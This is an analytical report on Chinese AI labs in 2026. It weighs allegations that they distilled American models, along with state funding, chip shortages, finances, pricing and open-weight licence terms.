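Distillation isn't illegal in itself. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers who defended Moonshot argued that a model's output isn't copyrighted. But OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic's complaint is also about fraudulent accounts, which the defense that distillation is a standard technique doesn't address.

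### How much of the progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee concluded in November that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on extracted capabilities. All of these people have a stake in this dispute, as do the sceptics who build models in the West, since some of them also train on other models' outputs.

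The three agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out more than six months after R1, so DeepSeek couldn't have used them to train the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3. But the list doesn't include o1, the OpenAI reasoning model already available when DeepSeek built R1, so it does little to explain the original R1, the release that made DeepSeek famous. OpenAI's separate accusation could still be true.

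The timing of Kimi K3's release also raises doubts about the claim that Moonshot trained it on Fable 5's outputs. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on July 1 and Kimi K3 launched on July 15. Moonshot may have had longer, because Cloutier and colleagues' figures imply that Fable 5 first came out around June 9, five weeks before Kimi K3. Neither period is long enough to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but a lab can fine-tune one in days. The agencies maintain that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable data. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because answers taken from another model mostly go into the first round of fine-tuning, and months of other work follow. It remains plausible that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of earlier Claude models.

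The best test of how much the American data helps would be an ablation, in which a lab trains the same model with and without it. No Chinese lab seems to have published one for a flagship model. The nearest thing is R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. It still learned to reason, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour. A researcher at the American AI company Zyphra concludes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that training on another model's reasoning is helpful but not necessary. R1-Zero is an imperfect test because its base model learned from web text that may have contained other models' answers.

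Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, a popular clue to their training data. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs, but a model could also pick up the phrase from web pages. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, uses such confusion about identity as one measure of distillation. This confusion can suggest where some of the data came from, but not how much the data improved the model.

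Lee and colleagues also warn that distillation can make a model worse at complex or novel tasks. V4 Pro's weaker results on held-out tests are consistent with this, but training for the public benchmarks or a general lack of ability could explain them equally well.

A more specific version of this argument concerns Kimi K3's weakness at attacking software. It never reached the hardest exploit level in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained mostly on Claude's outputs would have seen few examples of that skill. UK AISI and CAISI switched off such blocks when they tested the American models, which revealed abilities that ordinary customers could not have copied.

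That is possible, but a model that is weaker overall would also fail most often on the hardest tasks. Even if the 41 tasks were equally difficult, a general gap as large as the one CAISI measured between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 would reduce 20 successes to two or three.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is further evidence against the distillation explanation. The agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling too, but in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic found that the model can build complete exploits by itself. They compare this ability to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and released only to selected defenders, so Z.ai can hardly have learned the skill from ordinary access to that model. Z.ai may have got some help from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus, but its own explanation, that it built better training environments,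 is at least as likely.

The size of the campaigns doesn't closely match the labs' success either. In Anthropic's count, MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but the leading open-weight models that UK AISI and CAISI tested in 2026 came from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. The comparison is rough because Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected, and the labs may have used other American models more.

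Labs can also catch up by copying methods instead of outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power. Other labs can then replicate them. Once OpenAI had shown that long reasoning worked, DeepSeek knew the idea was worth pursuing, whether or not it had any of o1's outputs.

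Together, these tests suggest that distillation is one factor among several. It has probably saved Chinese labs money and months of work on particular skills, especially when entering a new field. Those who call it the main factor haven't published the evidence needed to show this, such as a large drop in performance when a lab trains without American data.

### What follows for American labs and policy

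The three agencies say distillation lets Chinese companies close the gap with American models without the usual spending on research, computing power and electricity, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. If distillation contributes even modestly, American labs are paying for part of the development of models that undercut their own, and the capability lag would depend partly on how soon Chinese labs can use each new American model. An American lab could lengthen the lag by keeping its best models private for longer, but it would lose sales in the meantime.

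Kratsios has argued that abilities built on distillation may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that a complete cutoff would cause only a temporary setback. The cutoff would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. China also has enough experts to write training examples, though hiring them would cost more. And as open-weight models improve, labs can train on their outputs instead.

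Providers are unlikely to cut off distillers completely, because distillers can hide among ordinary customers. To detect them, providers look for large numbers of similar requests, signs of coordination between accounts and unusual interest in narrow skills. The three agencies advise companies to share information about suspicious activity and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. The Next Web warns that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

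Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut US chip controls by letting Chinese developers draw on the abilities of American models. Anthropic sees distillation as an argument for those controls, because doing it at scale also requires advanced chips. Both points are reasonable, since a lab can replace some of its own computing with answers bought from American models but still needs its own chips for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

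## What the Chinese state pays for and provides

The Chinese government supports AI with investment funds, subsidised computing and electricity, public purchasing and national plans. Most of this help goes to the sector as a whole, especially to chipmakers, and much of the announced money seems to be unspent. State investors now own shares in several of the open-weight labs, but they invested in DeepSeek only after it had built the models that made it famous. Direct support probably explains a small part of the cost gap with American models.

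### Investment funds

The industry and finance ministries set up the national AI fund in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan, about $9 billion, and a planned life of 13 years. Nearly all of the money comes from the third phase of the national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, so adding the two funds' totals counts that money twice.

On October 19, 2026, Wei Wei, an industry ministry official, told reporters that the AI fund had invested in a number of good projects, without naming them or giving a total. A tally by the Chinese trade account 战投观察, *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), lists about 16 investments traced through company registrations and press reports. The published amounts total about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund after 21 months. The real total is probably higher because some stakes have no published price.

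Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists three publicly known direct investments by the national AI fund, all in developers of large models. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek and 1.4 billion into Kling, Kuaishou's video-generation business. It also joined a funding round at Moonshot.

Two older state funds also invest in AI, and 战投观察 compares all three.

| Fund | Announced size | What it has done |
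|---|---|---|
| National AI fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan | About 5.4 billion yuan traced, all in AI |
| China Internet Investment Fund (2017) | 100 billion yuan | Raised 30.1 billion yuan; at least 36 of its 100 companies work in AI |
| China Mobile's supply-chain fund (2022) | 26 billion yuan | About 43 of its 58 investments are in AI, quantum computing or robotics |

The second fund has raised less than a third of its announced size, and it has invested in 13 makers of AI chips and six developers of large models. Only a fraction of the funds' combined announced size of 186 billion yuan has gone to AI companies, and a smaller fraction to the labs that publish open weights.

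Local governments and state-owned companies run many more funds. According to figures from the data provider Zerone, cited in Chen (2026), *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, state-affiliated investors supplied over 90 percent of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. The figures cover commitments across all industries, so we can't tell from them how much money reached AI labs. But the state's share is large enough that a Chinese start-up will find it hard to avoid state money, even when it deals with a privately managed fund.

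### Computing vouchers and public data centres

With a computing voucher, a city pays part of a company's bill for renting chips from an approved data centre. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 1 billion yuan of AI vouchers, of which 600 million were for computing, 300 million for using other companies' models and 100 million for training data. At $2 per chip hour, 600 million yuan would buy about 42 million hours, enough for five pre-training runs the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. But Shanghai meant the vouchers for many companies, including ones that only build applications.

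Local governments have also built or sponsored data centres, often with poor planning. Osaji writes that they raced to build without realistic estimates of local demand or of how much electricity they could supply. In response, the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) gives the central government more control over where data centres go. The government is also building a national network that pools computing power so that companies can rent capacity in underused centres.

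Cheap capacity in half-empty data centres is useful for running models and for small experiments, but less useful for training a large model, which needs thousands of matching chips with fast links between them. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster.

### Electricity

In 2022, the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a programme that steers heavy computing work to western provinces, where energy is easier to get. Osaji credits it with making electricity, and so computing, cheaper. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were also subsidising power for some large data centres, cutting their bills by up to half, to about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of 9.1 cents for American industrial users.

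The subsidy applies only to data centres that use Chinese chips, which need 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output. If a data centre switches to chips that use 40 percent more electricity and then pays half as much per unit of electricity, its electricity bill falls by 30 percent, not 50. Part of the provinces' subsidy therefore compensates companies for using less efficient chips.

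Even the full electricity discount is small compared with a model's other costs. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, paying 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 9.1 would have saved about $360,000 on V4 Pro's pre-training, or just over 2 percent of its estimated cost.

### Domestic chips

In April 2025, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for a nationwide effort to make China self-reliant in AI hardware and software, according to MERICS (2025), a German research institute that studies China. Chips receive far more public money than models. The third phase of the Big Fund, the state's chip investment fund, alone has 344 billion yuan, almost six times the size of the AI fund it finances. MERICS concludes that the state concentrates its support on chips and on the software frameworks developers use to build models. The models benefit from a favourable environment but get much less direct help.

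This spending has not yet given Chinese labs cheap computing power. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP judged that China still could not make leading AI chips in the quantity or quality it needed, and that its developers depended partly on foreign cloud services. The committee wants tighter export controls, so it has a reason to stress China's dependence on foreign technology, but prices in China support its judgment. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost about 15 million yuan in China when DeepSeek began its second funding round and about 19 million four months later, more than five times the price in most countries, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

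At 19 million yuan, each B300 costs about $350,000. Spread over five years of constant use, that is about $8 an hour, compared with $1.60 or less at the foreign price. The electricity discount would save about 7 cents an hour per chip. For a lab that has to buy new Nvidia chips at these prices, scarcity adds far more to costs than the discount saves, though labs can also use older chips or Chinese chips, or rent chips abroad.

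### Public purchasing and national plans

The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council (China's cabinet) launched in August 2025, aims to spread AI through the economy. It set a target of over 70 percent adoption for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. The targets come with no single budget, but they put pressure on government offices and state-owned companies to buy AI products. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to use than about building human-level AI (Chan 2026).

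Open weights limit how much the labs earn from this demand. In early 2025, many Chinese city governments installed DeepSeek's R1 on their own servers. R1 is free to download and use, so most of the governments' spending probably went to the companies that sold and installed the servers.

National plans may matter more for the confidence they give investors and officials. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes an AI sector constrained by export controls but with "sustained state support" for open development and rapid deployment. This support makes it less risky for banks, cities and state-owned companies to spend money on AI, even when no official has told them to.

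### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

Until 2026, DeepSeek took no outside capital, and Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything with its own money. V3, R1 and the preview of V4 all date from this period. DeepSeek has offices in a state-subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, but nothing suggests that the subsidies came close to what High-Flyer spent on chips.

DeepSeek gave up its independence to pay for more computing power and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). It closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the founder, Liang, was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money. There had been speculation that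 the Big Fund would lead the round. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) describes Liang's contribution as a way to keep control while letting in other investors.

The national AI fund supplied about 1 billion yuan, or 2 percent of the round, reportedly on special terms. According to 智东西, every other outside investor had to put its money into an entity held by Liang, give up its voting rights and keep its shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The AI fund was exempt and holds its 0.28 percent stake directly. The stake is too small to decide a vote. It makes the state a registered shareholder, but the government has stronger ways to influence a Chinese company than voting its shares.

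The state fund doesn't seem to have overpaid. It paid 980 million yuan for 0.28 percent, which values the company at 350 billion yuan. According to a stock-exchange filing reported by AsiaOne, a private fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 percent, which implies a value of 351 billion. The state therefore paid about the same price as the private fund and got better rights, so it looks more like an investor with bargaining power than a donor.

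The second round was much larger and brought in far more public money. In July, DeepSeek planned to raise up to 50 billion yuan, but it doubled the target during the round because chip prices were rising and it wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* dates the round to October 2026. Some earlier press reports put the round at $12 billion or more.

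| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | 350–400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| State investors | About 1 billion yuan (2 percent) | About 28.5 billion yuan (27 percent) |

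The AI fund again gave only 1 billion yuan. Most of the state money came from two telecoms operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, and three financial companies: Citic Securities, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life. Each put in 2 billion to 8 billion yuan.

DeepSeek has not confirmed any of these amounts, but official records support them. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported on November 20 that the partnership for the second round owned 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, a stake worth about 106 billion yuan at the new valuation. China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities had each contributed about 7.7 percent of the round, or 8 billion yuan. Together, these two contributions make up over half of the state's share.

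Across both rounds, state investors supplied 19 percent of the money and now own about 5 percent of DeepSeek. The state's share of the funding could be higher, because private venture funds in China raise much of their own money from the state. Venture and private-equity firms contributed less than the declared state investors, so they supplied at most about 19 percent. If nine-tenths of that also came from public sources, in line with Zerone's figure for the whole market, the state's share of the funding would rise to at most 36 percent.

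State shareholders did not help pay for V3, R1 or the V4 preview. DeepSeek released its finished V4-Pro in August and V4.1-Flash in September, after the first funding round, but by then only 1 billion yuan of declared state money had come in. The 28.5 billion yuan can affect only DeepSeek's later work.

### Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai relied on the state much earlier. Between March and July 2025, Reuters reported investments of over 1 billion yuan from Hangzhou, 500 million from a state-owned group in Zhuhai, 300 million from Chengdu and 1 billion from two state-owned companies in Shanghai. These total about 2.8 billion yuan ($390 million), nearly four times Z.ai's revenue that year. The money arrived before Z.ai listed on the stock market in January 2026 and before it released its strongest open models, so it could well have helped pay for those models.

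Public customers probably helped too. According to Z.ai's listing prospectus, about 85 percent of its revenue in 2024 came from installing models on customers' own systems. Government bodies and state-owned companies often buy AI this way, but banks and other private firms do too, so the figure doesn't show how much of the revenue came from public customers.

The cities may still have made a good investment, since Z.ai's market value rose substantially after its listing, although its shares have also fallen sharply at times. Even a profitable public investment can give a company an advantage if no one else would have invested at the time. Z.ai also had private backers, including Alibaba and Tencent, so the state probably helped it raise more money, and faster, rather than rescuing it.

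Moonshot is somewhere between the other two. The AI fund joined its Series F round, which Caixin says valued the company at $35 billion. The trade account's tally lists the fund as the round's leader, while Caixin says only that it took part. Neither says how much the fund invested. The round reportedly raised a little over $3.5 billion, so even if the fund had supplied all of it, it would own about a tenth of Moonshot. Bianews' *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reported in July, based on registration records, that an investment vehicle of the national social security fund had also become a shareholder.

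### The House committees' report

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee go further in the foreword to their November report, where they write that leading Chinese developers are "sustaining heavy losses" with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. One of the report's main findings is that open-weight release is a deliberate Chinese strategy, "backed by state policy and capital", to make other countries dependent. Annex B briefly covers state support.

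The AI fund's stakes, China Mobile's shares in DeepSeek and Shanghai's vouchers are examples of the three kinds of support. The chairmen also cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which shows that Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese models.

It is harder to show that the labs depend on this support. State funds provided 2 percent of DeepSeek's first round and 27 percent of its second, so most of the money covering its costs is private. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, three American companies that use Chinese models. These companies can explain why they chose a Chinese model but have no access to its developer's accounts. The committees also received classified briefings, which might contain better evidence, but the public can't check it.

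### How much of the cost gap state support explains

State support can't directly explain why Chinese models take less computing power to train. The estimate that a Chinese model costs between a fifth and two-thirds as much to train as an American one uses the same price per chip hour for both countries, so it reflects a difference in the amount of computing. Cheap electricity or subsidised chips would lower the Chinese cost further. Public money could have reduced the computing needed only indirectly, by paying for the universities that trained the engineers or for research that made the models more efficient.

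Subsidies could matter more for the prices that customers pay. If a lab got a voucher for 30 percent of its computing bill and saved another 3 percent through cheap power, its computing costs would fall by a third, and a competitor without that help would pay about 1.5 times as much. That advantage would be valuable, but far smaller than the 45-fold gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 in UK AISI's study, or the roughly 15-fold gap that remains after allowing for their release dates. The 30 percent figure is also generous, since there is no public evidence that DeepSeek received vouchers on that scale.

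The best argument that the state plays a larger role is that it can provide capital. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, lists the state's ability to raise money and absorb research costs as one of five reasons for the large number of Chinese open models. It refers to "financial repression", which means holding down the interest savers earn so that favoured borrowers can get money cheaply. A state investor may also accept a later or lower return than a private one would.

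State capital could be much cheaper for DeepSeek than private capital. If private investors wanted a return of 20 percent a year and state investors accepted 5 percent, the difference on the 29.5 billion yuan that declared state investors have put into DeepSeek would be worth about 4.4 billion yuan ($660 million) a year. That is over 20 times the estimated $31 million cost of V4 Pro's final training run, and it could pay for years of low prices.

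But there is little sign so far that state investors have offered such terms to DeepSeek. The AI fund bought at the same price as a private investor in the first round, and China Mobile invested through the same partnership as Tencent in the second. Both telecoms operators sell cloud services, which gives them commercial reasons to want a share in a popular model. Private investors may also have paid more because they expect the state to protect DeepSeek, a kind of support that wouldn't appear in any budget and that nobody can measure.

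Direct state support probably explains less than a tenth of the cost gap between DeepSeek's models up to V4 and American frontier models. The share could be larger for Z.ai, which depended on local governments at an earlier stage. It may grow for both companies' future models as more state money reaches them, but some of that money will only offset the high price of chips. Other public spending won't reach the labs because it went into data centres in places with too little demand or power.

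### Public support for American AI

The United States also subsidises AI, mostly through tax breaks and public contracts. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, gave up $928 million in sales tax on data-centre equipment in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's audit commission. That is more than the 5.4 billion yuan (about $800 million) of investment traced to China's national AI fund in its first 21 months. The comparison is rough because the fund receives shares for its money and Virginia does not, but it makes the Chinese fund look less exceptional.

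US federal money has gone to both chips and models. In August 2025, the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded. That sum is about the size of China's whole AI fund. The month before, the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Like the announced size of a Chinese fund, that ceiling may be more than is actually spent. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

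American labs rely less on state shareholders because they can raise far more from private investors. In China, the state supplies most of the money in the private-equity market, so a lab may end up with public shareholders simply because it needs a lot of capital. American export controls also make advanced chips scarce and expensive in China, which probably raises Chinese labs' costs by more than Beijing's electricity and computing subsidies lower them.

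## Whether the low prices and free releases can last

Low prices will probably last for older and smaller models, but this is less certain for the best ones. The two Chinese labs that publish accounts charge enough to cover the direct cost of answering requests, but not nearly enough to pay for their research. Investors have given both enough cash for several years, so chip supply may limit them before money does. During 2026, several labs raised prices or made large hosting companies negotiate, and the Chinese government drafted export controls that could cover the strongest models.

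### What a lab can sell when the weights are free

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to the model without having paid to develop it. Three days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, Microsoft's cloud customers could use the model through the American hosting company Fireworks AI, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

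Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens to run, and its developer needs another 50 cents to pay for research. A host with the same running costs can charge $1.20 and make a profit. If the developer matches that price, it recovers less than half of what it needs for research. If it doesn't, it loses customers.

A lab can avoid this by selling the model before anyone else has it. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for about 12 days before publishing the weights. It planned the same gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on October 23 with the weights promised for November 4 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). This is a short head start, since many companies take more than 12 days to choose a supplier.

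DeepSeek relies more on running its models cheaply. In leaked notes from an investor meeting, quoted by the Chinese technology publication 硅星人Pro, Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek sets prices to earn back its costs in ten months, and that other hosts can't match those costs. If he meant the cost of the chips, and the chips last five years, DeepSeek's hosting is very profitable. But that profit would still have to pay for research, and DeepSeek publishes no accounts. Its price increase in August also made it easier for other hosts to undercut it.

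### Revenue and losses

Z.ai and MiniMax have to publish their results because they are listed in Hong Kong. The table covers the first half of 2026, with Z.ai's figures converted at 6.75 yuan to the dollar. The amounts come from Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) and 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (2026). Z.ai's 2025 revenue comes from CAISI.

| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in all of 2025 | $105 million | $79 million |
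| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $141 million | $117 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $316 million | $297 million |
| Adjusted loss | $291 million | $293 million |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, mainly the computing power used to serve customers. Both companies have positive gross margins, so each one's services as a whole bring in more than their direct cost. The losses come mostly from research, on which each company spent more than twice its revenue.

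MiniMax's adjusted loss, which excludes pay in shares and changes in the book value of financial instruments, more than doubled. Headlines such as Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026) refer to the net loss, which fell by 11 percent, mostly because of an accounting effect. While MiniMax was private, any rise in the value of its preferred shares counted as a loss. This ended when the shares became ordinary ones at the listing.

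Z.ai's finances are improving faster. Its income from API calls, or requests from customers' software to the model, rose from 29 million yuan to 825 million in a year, and the gross margin on those calls went from slightly below zero to 24.6 percent. 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*, reports that Z.ai's average API price has doubled since the start of the year, while its computing cost per token has fallen by about 80 percent.

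Z.ai's sales have grown a great deal since June. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) puts the company's annualised revenue in August, which is one month's sales multiplied by 12, at $1.6 billion. Z.ai therefore sold almost as much in August as in the first half of the year.

In the first half, Z.ai's gross profit covered 12 percent of its research spending. At August's rate of sales and a margin of 24.6 percent, gross profit would cover about 60 percent. Z.ai would need annual revenue of about $2.6 billion to cover all of it. Goldman Sachs expects the company to reach annualised revenue of $2.5 billion by the end of 2026, according to TMTPost's *MiniMax 的中报魔术* (2026). But Z.ai's research spending grew by a third in a year, and it also has to pay for sales and administration, so it would probably still lose money at that revenue.

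MiniMax is further from covering its costs. It claimed annualised revenue of $800 million in August, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). At its first-half margin, that much revenue would pay for about a quarter of its research. The $800 million is less certain than Z.ai's figure, because TMTPost cites suspicions that MiniMax calculated it by multiplying one week's sales by 52.

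The House committee chairmen's claim that leading Chinese developers are "sustaining heavy losses" is accurate for Z.ai and MiniMax. It cannot be checked for Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are private and have not published a profit or loss.

### How long the money lasts

Dividing a company's cash by its monthly loss gives a rough estimate of how long its money will last. At the end of June, Z.ai had 3.99 billion yuan, enough to cover its adjusted loss of about 327 million yuan a month for 12 months. In July, it sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion, or about 27 billion yuan. Together, the two sums would cover losses at the same rate for almost eight years.

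MiniMax also raised money in July, and its managers said in August that it had over $3 billion. That money would last about five years if MiniMax kept losing $49 million a month, as it did in the first half, but the loss was growing quickly. Citi expects an adjusted loss of about $710 million for all of 2026. If the loss then doubled every year, MiniMax would run out of money in the first half of 2028.

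These estimates are probably optimistic, because companies pay for chips up front but spread the cost across their reported losses over the chips' useful life. MiniMax has promised to spend about 80 percent of its July proceeds on AI infrastructure, and has raised the limit on its three-year purchases from Alibaba Cloud to $1.2 billion, up from $375 million.

DeepSeek is better funded than either. It raised about 155 billion yuan in 2026, which would last about four years even if it lost money ten times as fast as Z.ai.

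All these companies could therefore keep prices low for some time if their owners agreed. But without its July share sale, Z.ai would have had to cut spending or find new money within a year, and investors' enthusiasm can change quickly. MiniMax's shares fell by about 25 percent in two trading days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. By late August, Z.ai's shares had lost about 60 percent of their peak value, though they still traded at ten times their listing price. CAISI notes that Z.ai plans to list in Shanghai to raise more capital.

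### The shortage of chips

A lab with plenty of cash may still be unable to buy enough computing power. The first broad US controls on selling advanced AI chips to China took effect on October 7, 2022, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) notes. Washington has changed the rules several times since. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again that summer. In January 2026, it began to consider licences case by case for the more powerful H200, but not for the newer B300.

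Z.ai faces an extra obstacle because the US Commerce Department has put it on the Entity List, a register of organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. The company has responded by using more Chinese chips. It says it runs GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model with 18 billion active parameters, on a cluster of about 100,000 Chinese chips, and that tuning has made the service three times as fast as when it started. Z.ai measured that gain against its own initial setup, so the figure can't be used to compare the chips with Nvidia's.

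Running a small model is also easier than training a large one, because a host can split requests among many separate groups of chips, while a training run needs thousands of chips working closely together. Chinese chips, including Huawei's, could therefore ease the shortage for inference well before they ease it for training. Using them for inference would also free a lab's Nvidia chips to train its next model.

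Labs can also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. US prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Relying on smuggled chips is risky for a business that has to serve customers every day, because one seizure or arrest can cut off the supply.

Moonshot has already lost sales because of the shortage. It stopped selling new consumer subscriptions on July 19, after two days of demand far above its forecasts, and kept its remaining capacity for existing subscribers, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A company that can't serve extra customers gains nothing from cutting prices.

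DeepSeek's higher peak prices make sense for the same reason. If demand during its seven peak hours is twice as high as in the other 17, half of the chips it needs for the peak sit idle the rest of the day. Spreading the same work evenly over the day would require about 35 percent fewer chips. The real saving would be smaller because some customers can't wait until evening, but a higher peak price gives the others a reason to wait.

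Chip shortages can also delay new models, because a chip answering requests can't train the next model at the same time. A lab that gets more customers than it expected must either turn some away, as Moonshot did, or slow its research.

### Prices rise in China and fall in America

DeepSeek announced its August price increase on the same day it published V4-Pro's finished weights. Z.ai raised its API prices by 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and usage still grew by 400 percent, according to 硅星人Pro.

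MiniMax also tried to raise prices and failed. When it released M3 on June 1, it charged twice as much as for the previous version, M2.7. Its shares fell by almost 16 percent that day, and about a week later it permanently halved the price, returning it to M2.7's level. TMTPost attributes the failure to the model's quality. M3 scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 57 for Kimi K3. A lab can apparently raise prices when its model is among the best available, but a weaker model has too many cheap substitutes.

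Even Z.ai has not raised all its prices. It charges about a tenth as much for GLM-5.3-Flash as for its larger models, so customers with simple tasks can still get very low prices.

American companies, by contrast, held down prices during the summer. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent, and Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5, according to Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. An 80 percent cut erases the price advantage of a rival that had charged a fifth as much. After these changes, the price gap between some Chinese and American models was modest. Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, compared with $10 for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.

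Liu attributes the American price cuts to Chinese competition. That is plausible, but the cost of a given level of performance was falling quickly anyway, and OpenAI also competes with Google and Anthropic. The cuts might have come a little later without the Chinese models.

Spending on OpenRouter suggests that American labs can still charge more for difficult work. In the month to August, eight of the platform's top ten models by tokens processed were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 types of task. An entrepreneur in Los Angeles told Liu that GLM-5.2 matched Claude on about 70 percent of his daily work. If that is typical, competition will keep prices low for most routine tasks, and American labs will charge more for harder work.

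### Licences for the largest hosts

Several labs now let almost everyone use their weights for free but require large hosting companies to make a deal with them. 硅星人Pro compared the terms of the main releases from April to August 2026.

| Model | Who needs separate permission |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 (April) | Any commercial user |
| MiniMax M3 (June) | Commercial users whose product earns over $20 million a year |
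| Kimi K3 (July) | Hosts with total revenue over $20 million in any 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosts, and makers of coding or office assistants, with total revenue over $50 million |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August) | All commercial hosts and makers of such assistants |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | Nobody (MIT licence) |

The Kimi K3 licence exempts companies of any size that use the model internally. For companies that host the model, the revenue threshold counts all income of the host and its affiliates, whatever the source. A cloud company with billions in revenue therefore needs an agreement even if it has sold little access to Kimi K3, while a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from hosting it owes Moonshot nothing.

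Alibaba's terms also protect its own products. The licence for Qwen3.8-Max restricts coding and office assistants because Alibaba sells its own, but it doesn't restrict translation tools or shopping services. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B still has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Software companies such as MongoDB and Elastic made similar licence changes from 2018 onwards, after cloud providers began selling their free software as a service.

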